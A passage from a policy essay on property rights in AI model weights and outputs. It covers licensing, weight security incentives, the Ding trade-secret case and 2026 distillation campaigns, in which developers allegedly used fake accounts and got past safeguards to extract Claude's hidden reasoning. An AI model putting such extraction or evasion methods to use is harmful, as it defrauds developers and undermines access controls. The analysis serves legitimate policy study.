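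Models with no licence would be a bigger problem. The breakdown by Jewitt and colleagues leaves out about a million models, most of which probably had no stated licence. People can use such a model without permission if nobody owns the weights, but under an automatic right they would need it. Compulsory registration or a high investment threshold would keep most small models free of new rights. But many small models are fine-tuned versions of expensive ones, and the original developer might still have rights in them.

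Merged models would be especially difficult to clear. People make them by combining the weights of several models, for instance by averaging the weights of different fine-tuned versions of the same parent. A merge of four fine-tuned versions could have five owners, including the parent's developer. If each licence independently had a 90% chance of being clear, the chance that all five were clear would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten owners it would be 35%. Hobbyists might ignore the problem, but companies would have good reason to avoid merged models.

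### Which developers would change their behaviour?

A new right probably wouldn't lead developers of frontier models to publish their best work. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder model closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. A right against copying would not make a dangerous model safe to publish, or stop rivals from studying published weights for ideas.

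Meta's recent decisions suggest that legal protection has little influence on when it publishes model weights. Meta released the first Muse Spark model as a closed model in April 2026. In September, it still planned to publish version 1.2 but had not decided about the newer version 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, just after launching Muse Wonder. The legal status of weights didn't change over those months, so other considerations must explain why Meta opened some models and kept others closed.

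Some reasons for releasing models openly are strategic. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented open models as a way to challenge Chinese developers (Fortune, 2026). A company with these aims wants people to copy its model.

A developer that releases its weights openly may still want other companies to pay. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free. Meta can easily identify the companies that host the model, such as Together AI and Fireworks, and make contracts with them. A property right would mainly help Meta against a host that got the weights elsewhere and refused to sign a contract.

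The EU's AI Act gives some developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. It exempts models released under open-source licences from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risks. A small developer that started charging companies for its model might lose the exemption and have to spend part of the new income on paperwork. A frontier developer has less to lose, because its best models probably fall outside the exemption anyway.

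Developers that depend on licence fees are the most likely to publish their models because of a new right. Some software companies offer a program for free under a copyleft licence and sell a different licence to customers who don't want to share their own code. This works because copyright stops those customers from ignoring the free licence's terms. With a right in weights, the maker of a model for reading medical scans could publish it for research and charge hospitals and equipment companies to use it. Researchers would gain access to a model that the company might otherwise give only to paying customers under a confidentiality agreement.

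A right would give universities and volunteers little reason to publish more, since many of them already want people to copy their work for free. A university that wanted to release a fine-tuned model would have to check more carefully whether it had permission from the owner of the original model. An anonymous hobbyist could skip the check, so the right might discourage careful publishers more than careless ones.

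### Openness and safety

Even if a right led to more releases under restrictive licences, those releases would not necessarily be safe. Licence restrictions work best against companies with reputations, assets and customers to lose, and much less well against someone who downloads a model anonymously and uses it for fraud.

The licences of open image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit users from making sexual images of people without their consent, but many people have made them anyway. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such a term. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models, but under a state law on unfair business practices, which didn't require a property right in the weights.

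A special right might make it easier for a developer to win such a case, but it would not help the developer find anonymous offenders. The developer also might not want to pay for lawsuits that mainly protect other people.

Developers of closed models can act against misuse without going to court. When a political group used OpenAI's model to imitate the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the account of the developer who had built the imitation. Meta can't do the same with Muse Spark Open, because users can run the model on their own computers. It has 816 billion weights, but two Apple desktop computers can run it. Meta gave it extra safety training before release, but users can undo that training by changing the weights.

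Developers also can't recall published weights, which is a problem under California's AI Transparency Act. The Act requires hidden labels in AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add these labels, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The developer of a closed model can enforce this by cutting off access, but weights that the licensee has downloaded will keep working after the licence ends.

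A property right would make revocation somewhat more useful. Suppose a developer discovers a month after release that its model gives reliable help with making a weapon. It could tell Hugging Face and commercial hosts to remove the file, and could sue those that refused. Reputable companies would stop offering the model, and fewer people would come across it. But people who had already downloaded the file could keep using it and pass it on. The developer might also lack the legal power to withdraw permission, because some licences, including Apache 2.0, are irrevocable.

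Open release can also improve safety. In a June 2023 letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak, US senators acknowledged the argument that open access lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. A fix helps companies that install it, but someone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version. If a new right led a developer to publish a dangerous model, the public could be less safe even if every company obeyed the licence.

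## Would owners guard their weights better or worse?

A developer with a closed model relies on security to prevent theft and on the law to deal with thieves. A special right would strengthen the law, so developers might spend less on security. That would be more worrying for weights than in most industries, where it would mainly save money, because a stolen model could harm many people besides its owner. But owners would probably recover so little after a theft that the right would change their spending only slightly.

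### Why trade-secret law requires precautions

In *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*, a judgment of the federal appeals court in Chicago, Posner (1991) explained why trade-secret law requires holders to take reasonable precautions.

Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and kept the drawings for its spare parts in a vault. Its 200 engineers could sign drawings out and copy them, and so could the outside workshops that made the parts. A competitor run by a former Rockwell employee had 100 of the drawings. The trial judge dismissed Rockwell's claim because the company's precautions seemed perfunctory.

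Posner treated precautions mainly as evidence. If an owner guards a secret well, a rival who has it probably got it dishonestly, and an owner who hardly guards a secret can't think it is worth much. Requiring precautions also prevents windfalls, since an owner who has let a secret become public would have lost it anyway. But Posner thought a jury could find that Rockwell had done enough, because "perfect security is not optimum security". If Rockwell had banned copying, for example, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing.

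A right based on investment would not require the owner to take precautions. A developer that spent $500 million on a model would own the weights even if it left them on an open server. Fishman and Varadarajan (2024) find that many American courts already consider what a trade secret cost to develop, although no statute requires it. The new right would make that cost the main test.

The requirement to take reasonable precautions might matter less than it seems. Posner weighed the cost of each precaution against its benefit to the owner, in a case about spare parts for printing presses, where harm to outsiders was hardly an issue. Under that approach, a developer can meet the standard by guarding a dangerous model only as well as its own commercial interests justify. The rule mostly affects developers that fall well below that level, because they can lose their trade-secret protection.

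### The case for spending less on security

Friedman, Landes and Posner argue in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (1991) that legal protection saves companies from spending too much on secrecy. Their main example is a 1970 case in which a competitor hired a pilot to photograph a chemical plant that du Pont was building, so that it could learn about du Pont's manufacturing process. The pilot hadn't trespassed, but the court ruled for du Pont. If it had ruled the other way, companies like du Pont might have put expensive temporary roofs over their building sites, and their competitors would have kept paying for aerial photography.

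Friedman and his co-authors express the owner's problem as a sum to minimise:

$$L^* = [\,p(1-q) + q(1-p) + pq\,]\,L + x + y$$

*L* is what the owner loses if the secret gets out. *p* is the chance of theft, which falls as the owner spends more on preventing it (*x*). *q* is the chance of losing the secret by accident or through reverse engineering, which falls with separate spending (*y*). The bracket is the chance that the secret gets out in at least one of these ways. A law against theft lowers *p* by deterring some thieves. Each extra dollar of *x* then prevents less theft, so the owner spends less on preventing it.

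Friedman and colleagues also explain why the law traditionally gave no remedy for the accidental loss of a secret. An owner can easily avoid accidents, whereas competitors would have to check everything they read for secrets released by mistake. Most American states have since adopted a statute that gives owners a remedy against people who know they received a secret by accident. A special right could go further by protecting a developer that published its weights by mistake, even against people who didn't know it was a mistake. That would weaken the developer's reason to be careful.

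*The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley 2008) adds evidence from countries where companies couldn't rely on the courts. Robert Sherwood found that companies in Mexico and Brazil built walls, hired armed guards and gave jobs to relatives instead of better-qualified strangers. They were also reluctant to let outside manufacturers use secret processes, even when the outsiders could have used them more efficiently. An owner must pay for physical protection in advance, often separately for each secret, but pays for a lawsuit only if somebody takes a secret.

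AI developers could benefit in the same way. With stronger legal protection, a developer might let a hospital or an outside safety laboratory hold a copy of weights that it now keeps on its own servers. The extra copies would make theft easier, but they would also be useful.

Lemley's argument doesn't support a right that exists regardless of secrecy, because Lemley wants to keep the secrecy requirement. If somebody might own even public facts, Lemley argues, people would hesitate to use any information they hadn't developed themselves. Developers of closed models already have most of the protection that Lemley defends, and a new right would mainly add claims against later recipients.

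The evidence that law replaces security spending is thin. Besen and Raskind (1991) were less optimistic than Friedman and colleagues about the efficiency of intellectual property law and called for more empirical work. *Trade Secret Law and Information Development Incentives* suggests that trade-secret law may add little to the protection companies arrange for themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy* warns that overly strong trade-secret law could encourage wasteful security spending, presumably because owners have to show they took precautions.

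The biggest difference between weights and ordinary trade secrets is who bears the harm from theft. Friedman and colleagues point out that an owner's loss is partly offset by gains to others, because competitors can use a stolen secret productively and customers benefit from the competition. Society may therefore want less protection for a manufacturing process than its owner does. If criminals can use a stolen model for cyberattacks, society may want much more protection than the model's owner does.

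### A worked example

Suppose a security upgrade costs $20 million and cuts the chance of theft from 9% to 6%. A theft would cost the owner $1 billion, so the upgrade saves the owner $30 million on average and is worth buying. Now suppose a special right would let the owner recover half of its loss from people who used the stolen weights. The upgrade would then save the owner only $15 million on average, less than its price, so the owner wouldn't buy it.

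In general, the owner buys the upgrade if

$$\Delta p\,(1-r)\,L > c$$

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of theft, *r* the share of the loss that the owner recovers, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the upgrade. With these numbers, the owner stops buying once it expects to recover more than a third of its loss.

If a theft would also do $2 billion of harm to other people, the upgrade saves society $90 million. Compensation doesn't change that figure, because it only moves money between parties. Some of the owner's loss might be a gain to people who get a cheaper model, but even if all of it were, the upgrade would still save society $60 million.

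Owners already underinvest in security under present law. If the upgrade cost $50 million, the owner wouldn't buy it, although it would save society far more. A right that let owners recover half their losses would make this underinvestment worse.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Saving to the owner | Does the owner buy? | Saving to society |
|---|---|---|---|
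| The owner recovers nothing | $30 million | Yes | $90 million |
| The owner recovers half | $15 million | No | $90 million |
| The owner recovers half, but the right raises the loss from a theft to $1.5 billion | $22.5 million | Yes | $105 million |
| The owner recovers half from private thieves and nothing from foreign states, which commit half of the thefts | $22.5 million | Yes | $90 million |
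| The owner recovers half, and the right deters a third of thefts | $10 million | No | $60 million |

In the third row, the right makes the weights more valuable. This gives the owner more reason to prevent theft only if a theft would destroy the added value. If the added value comes from licence fees that law-abiding companies would keep paying after a theft, the owner has no extra reason to prevent one.

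In the fourth row, the right does little to weaken an owner's incentive to guard against foreign states. They are usually beyond the courts' reach, so the owner can't expect compensation from them.

The last row is closest to what Friedman and colleagues have in mind. The owner skips the upgrade, but because the law deters some thieves, the chance of theft is still 6%, the same as with the upgrade under present law. Society saves $20 million at no extra risk, but it would be better off with both the right and the upgrade, which would reduce the chance of theft to 4%.

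Expecting to recover half of the loss is also optimistic. The owner would have to find defendants who could pay $500 million, and companies that rich have the most to lose by using stolen weights. If the owner expected to recover only 5%, the upgrade would save it $28.5 million, so the owner would still buy the upgrade. A special right would therefore probably reduce security spending only slightly, mostly by cutting measures that were already barely worth their cost.

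### How well do developers protect their weights?

The standard way to describe the security of weights is the five-level scale in RAND's 2024 report. A developer at the first level can stop amateurs. The second level is meant to stop professional attackers who make a moderate effort, and the third to stop cybercrime groups and most insiders. At the fourth, a developer can resist routine operations by the most capable states, and at the fifth, it can resist even those states' top-priority operations. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

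Developers still lacked some basic precautions at the time of *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker said that developers sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected them to increasingly restrict the files to data centres.

Developers' voluntary commitments stop short of RAND's highest security level. In February 2025 Google DeepMind published recommendations based on RAND's levels, with stricter security for more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, which were designed to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, but not the most sophisticated state operations.

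*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first revision of a fifth-level standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable attackers. It is meant to limit how much security slows work, the problem Posner described with the engineers and their single drawing. Researchers who can't easily reach a model's weights run fewer experiments, and a developer may care more about that delay than about the price of the equipment.

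Developers also have secrets besides weights, such as training methods and other know-how. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework to these secrets and identified 44 ways to steal them. A right in weights wouldn't cover these secrets, so developers would still need to protect them. Many of the measures that do so, such as vetting staff and monitoring the network, also protect weights. This is another reason to expect only a small drop in security spending.

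### What criminal law reached in the Ding case

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved an insider, and it shows how little an owner may recover. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

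The documents described Google's specialised chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running models. Prosecutors didn't list any model weights among the stolen secrets, so a special right in weights would have made no difference. Trade-secret law covered all the stolen material.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge let the theft counts stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After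 IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October.

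Criminal law can punish an insider who stays within reach of the police, and the threat of prison may deter others. But if a court ordered an engineer to pay $500 million for stealing weights, the developer would be very unlikely to collect it. The developer could recover that much only from companies that used the stolen weights.

Ding's lawyers also argued at trial that Google's documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). That definition requires reasonable precautions, so a company that wants to use trade-secret law has to be ready to defend its security in court. A special right would remove that need for claims over weights, although prosecutors in a trade-secret case would still have to prove that the owner took reasonable precautions.

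### A right conditional on audited security

Lawmakers could restore owners' incentive to guard their weights by letting them recover damages only if an independent auditor had certified their security before the theft. The auditor could use RAND's security levels, perhaps requiring the third level for most frontier models and a higher one for the most dangerous.

Suppose the developer needs the $20 million upgrade to pass. Without it, the developer faces a 9% chance of losing $1 billion, an expected loss of $90 million. With it, the developer faces a 6% chance of losing $1 billion and recovering half, an expected loss of $30 million. The upgrade cuts its expected loss by $60 million, compared with $30 million if it can recover nothing and $15 million under an unconditional right. Making the right conditional therefore strengthens the developer's incentive to buy the upgrade, which an unconditional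 right would weaken.

The advantage depends on how much the developer expects to recover. If it expects to recover 5%, the upgrade saves it $33 million, only slightly more than if there were no right. Against foreign states, the condition would add almost nothing.

It also makes no sense for published weights, which have no secrecy to audit. The statute would need separate rules for open releases.

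A harsher version, in which a developer without a certificate had no right at all, could harm the public. Developers with poor security are the most likely to lose their weights, and without the right they couldn't make websites remove the file. It would be better to deny them damages but still let them obtain court orders against distribution. Another approach is that of Nevada's trade-secret statute, cited by Lemley, which treats information posted online as still secret if the owner gets it removed within a reasonable time. This rule rewards a quick response, but it wouldn't help once thousands of people were sharing the file directly with one another.

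Audits are imperfect too. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its written security policy without noticing that the policy misses an obvious weakness. Developers would probably choose and pay their auditors, and might favour lenient ones. A certificate could also be out of date by the time of the theft. Companies accused of using stolen weights would have reason to challenge the certificate, as Rockwell's competitor challenged Rockwell's precautions, and might demand details of the developer's defences in court. A judge could keep those details confidential, but each additional person who saw them would add some risk of a leak.

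A strict security standard could also cost a small developer more than its model is worth, even if the model is harmless. Lawmakers could base the required level of security on how dangerous a model is, but they would then need someone to test for dangerous capabilities as well as security.

Lawmakers could improve security more directly without using property rights. They could require developers of dangerous models to meet a given level of security and fine those that didn't, whether or not anyone stole the weights. They could also make a developer with poor security liable for some of the harm that a stolen model does. In the example, liability for a quarter of the $2 billion would raise the value of the upgrade to the owner from $15 million to $30 million, even if the owner could still recover half of its own loss. Both measures would work against theft by foreign states, because the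 courts would only need to reach the developer, not the thief.

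## Could a right stop rivals training on a model's outputs?

A right against copying weight files would not stop distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs and copies no weights. A right that covered outputs could forbid it, and since February 2026 American developers have published a good deal of evidence that rivals do it on a huge scale. But much of what these developers complain about is fraud, which governments can punish without giving anyone ownership of a model's outputs.

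### Why a copy-only right misses distillation

A distiller trains its student model to make the teacher's answers more likely. In the simplest version, the student's loss on a prompt *x* is

$$L(W_S) = -\sum_t \log P_{W_S}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *W*ₛ stands for the student's weights, *y*ₜ for the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer and *y*₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens before it. The loss is lowest when the student gives a high probability to every token the teacher wrote. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula, and the student can have a different size and architecture. A court that compared the two weight files would find no copying.

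Copyright doesn't give AI companies a general right to stop rivals training on a model's outputs, because American law protects those outputs only where a person contributed enough to them. Sokhansanj argues that companies shouldn't be able to use copyright to own the other outputs indirectly, because they would then control later uses of text they did not write.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed of the February claims. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted roughly 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 13 million from MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts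 at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces the rewards for reinforcement learning. MiniMax focused on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It described this evidence but did not publish the logs. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the claims.

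Google reported a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to try to "free-ride" on American models.

The dispute became more political in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims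 of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China rejected them too, and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently.

Xian's dates are doubtful, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Five weeks is still very little time to train a model of that size from scratch. But a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training, and Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models long before then.

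Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three developers. It attributes more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in just 14 days of July. Not all of these exchanges were purely for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus, a different line of Claude models from Fable.

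American security agencies made similar accusations in an advisory that month. eSecurity Planet reports that China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. That description of distillation is true, and American developers accept it, but it doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts.

### How much does a student learn?

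The number of exchanges a company collected doesn't measure how much better its model became. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February claims would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.26% of the 12.5 trillion that Motif 3's developers used. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 2.4%. Even a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal, because developers typically use such material late in training, after the model has learned the language, to teach it to reason or use tools.

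Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It says it also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even if the exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because the model acquires general reasoning ability. Anthropic gives no figures for either finding and has a commercial interest in both. But it is unusually well placed to test them, since it can distil its own models.

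American officials have described the effect of distillation in different ways. In April, Kratsios wrote that distillers can't reproduce the full abilities of American models but can sell similar models for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also doubted the gains would last. By September, the security agencies had concluded from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy (CyberScoop). Both views could be right, because a company can depend heavily on a method that never gets it to the frontier.

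Sceptics point to the Chinese companies' own inventions. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as the company's own. Fedasiuk expects ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

Sokhansanj noticed that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax in the February figures, yet made some of China's best models. That was a reasonable point in July, but Anthropic's later figures weaken it. DeepSeek collected 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, so it averaged more than five times its February total each day. The earlier count may have missed most of DeepSeek's exchanges, or DeepSeek may have started relying on distillation only after it had built strong models.

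A controlled experiment would be more informative than any of these arguments. Researchers could train three copies of the same model with the same computing power: one without a teacher model's answers, one with answers from a closed model, and one with answers from a freely available model. Comparing them would show how much the answers helped and how much the closed model added. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study these questions, including whether open-weight models already offer the same help.

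### What American law offers now

Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation would probably fail, because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from a model. The closest precedent is *Compulife v Newman*, in which a federal appeal court let a claim proceed over the mass collection of life-insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could ask for a quote, but somebody who collected enough of them could rebuild a valuable part of the private database behind the site. But a model's answers aren't pieces of its weight file, so a rival can't reconstruct the weights from ordinary answers, however many it collects.

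Fedasiuk takes the opposite view of the secrets involved, and supports punishing "covert, industrial-scale extraction of American trade secrets" under existing law. The way the companies got access supports this argument, because federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A company that used false identities would therefore have trouble calling its campaign lawful reverse engineering. The developer would still have to show that the extracted information was a trade secret.

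Hidden reasoning may be such a secret. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain the full reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had got around its protections and obtained it. If so, they took something that Anthropic withholds even from paying customers, which makes a trade-secret claim much more plausible. Fedasiuk's position is therefore stronger than it seemed in the summer, but only for hidden reasoning, since ordinary answers are no more secret than before.

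The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, seems more promising to Sokhansanj. But in *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers probably doesn't violate it either.

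A company that returns under false names after the developer has cut it off is in a different legal position. Sokhansanj cites *United States v Cuomo*, in which an appeal court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to extract protected records from a public state website. Anthropic says the resellers that serve Chinese developers use stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. That conduct looks much more like *Cuomo* than *Van Buren*.

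The campaigns also broke the developers' terms of use, but suing over the breach would achieve little in practice. The account holders gave false names, the companies behind them are in China, and a distiller that paid for its answers could argue that the developer had received the agreed price. To prove a larger loss, the developer would have to show how much the answers improved the rival's model. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) describes the same difficulty for trade-secret claims in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), and adds that American authorities can hardly prosecute people overseas for computer fraud.

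These laws leave a gap when a company buys the answers from someone else. Anthropic says that resellers often save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them to Chinese developers. A buyer may never have had an account, so it is in much the same position as Ben with his reposted model. The table shows how the law would treat four ways of getting ordinary answers.

| How the rival gets the answers | Breach of terms | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Output-reaching right |
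|---|---|---|---|
| It opens an account honestly, then breaks the ban on training | Yes, if a court enforces the ban | Probably no violation | Infringement |
| It uses false identities after the developer has banned it | Yes, but hard to enforce | Probably a violation | Infringement |
| It buys saved conversations from a reseller | Not by the buyer, unless it also accepted the terms | Probably no violation, unless it took part in the fraud | Infringement |
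| It collects web pages that contain the answers | No | No violation | Infringement, unless the statute requires knowledge |

### Washington's response

The American government has treated distillation mainly as a security problem. In April 2026 the White House released a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, Kratsios accused foreign companies, most of them Chinese, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International. He also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. The White House proposed, among other things, sharing more information about distillation campaigns with AI companies. Lawfare doubted that the plan would deter Chinese laboratories.

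Congress has considered a tougher measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced on 15 April, would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and the foreign resellers that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The bill defines an attack as extracting a model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The extractor must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically ban such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries.

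The last of those three grounds is the most controversial. SUN MEDIA, a Taiwanese news outlet (2026), reports that critics consider terms of service a poor basis for federal sanctions because companies write the terms themselves and can change them often. The critics want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against every company it names.

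The bill as introduced defines "entities of concern" to include any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, even if that person is from a friendly country. A French start-up that used its own account but broke OpenAI's ban on training rival models would therefore qualify, while an American start-up that did the same would not.

The bill doesn't create property rights in a model's outputs. It defines a model's owner as an American person whose existing intellectual property or contractual rights are enough to control access to the model. An owner's complaint could put a foreign company under investigation, but the government would decide how to respond.

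Reports conflict on how far the bill has got. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without opposition in April. 虎嗅网 reported on 10 July that the House had passed it, but almost three weeks later SUN MEDIA mentioned only the committee's approval. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, by a student writer (Hansen, 2026), was still urging the federal government to pass the bill, so it had probably not become law by then. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation by mid-October.

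A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing that helps developers of open models. Anyone drafting a property right that covers model outputs would face the same problem, and a mistake there would do much more harm than one in a voluntary standard.

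### The case for a right in outputs

Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the NIST bill, told Johnson that competitors can free-ride on American developers, staying six to twelve months behind them for 5 to 10% of the spending. Contracts and anti-fraud laws can't fully prevent this, because some distillers get a model's answers without committing fraud themselves. A property right that covered outputs would bind everyone, including companies that bought saved conversations.

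Such a right could also make developers less secretive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google hid Gemini's reasoning from users because it feared distillation, although important early research had built on that reasoning. If developers could sue anyone who trained on their models' reasoning, they might show it again. But they would still have to worry about the distillers they complain about most, whom no court could reach.

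Sokhansanj shares the fairness objection to such a right and adds that the right would concentrate AI in the few companies with the most computing power and user data. Sokhansanj also worries that the right could emerge indirectly. If prosecutors began treating distillation as trade-secret theft in cases against Chinese companies, American companies could use the same theory to sue one another.

### Proving that a rival used the outputs

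An owner would have to prove that a rival obtained its model's answers and then trained on them. The owner's records can help with the first step, but they don't show what the rival did with the answers.

Even identifying distillers is difficult, because a single request from one can look like any other customer's. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 heaviest users are distillers, and a detection system catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the honest users, or 999 accounts. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would then belong to distillers. That may be accurate enough for deciding whom to ask for identification, but a court would need much stronger evidence before it banned the sale of a rival's model.

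Watermarks could provide better evidence. A developer can build a hidden statistical pattern into its model's text, and another model trained on enough of that text may reproduce the pattern. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk recounts. But a model could also pick up the pattern from web pages where people had posted the watermarked text. Similarly, if a model answers that it is Claude when users ask who made it, it could have learned that answer from web pages.

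Legislators could shift the burden of proof instead, as China's Supreme People's Court did in the case about fingertip-recognition software. A rival would then have to show where its training data came from. A large company could probably do this, but a small developer using dozens of datasets compiled by strangers might not know whether any contained a particular model's outputs.

### Researchers and customers

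Training on a stronger model's answers is routine in AI research. Elon Musk testified in a recent trial against OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Researchers also use strong models to grade weaker ones. A right over a model's outputs could cover this too, because the grades are outputs and the weaker model learns from them.

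An exception for non-commercial research would protect a university's experiments, but not a start-up's. It might not even protect a university that published the resulting model for companies to use. Fedasiuk warns that if nobody could distil American models, two or three frontier laboratories would gain at the expense of every other developer.

A strict right over outputs would also restrict ordinary customers, even where a developer's terms give them its rights in those outputs. Suppose an engineering firm has 50,000 reports, half of them drafted with Claude, and wants to train a small private model on them. The firm would need Anthropic's permission to train on its own reports. Lawmakers could exempt a customer's internal use, but they would also have to decide whether the firm could sell the reports to someone who wanted to train on them.

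The developer's claim to saved conversations is weaker still, because the user wrote part of each one. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in conversations that Chinese developers had fed into Claude. These people have at least as good a reason to object as Anthropic, and a right granted to developers would not help them.

### Text that is already on the web

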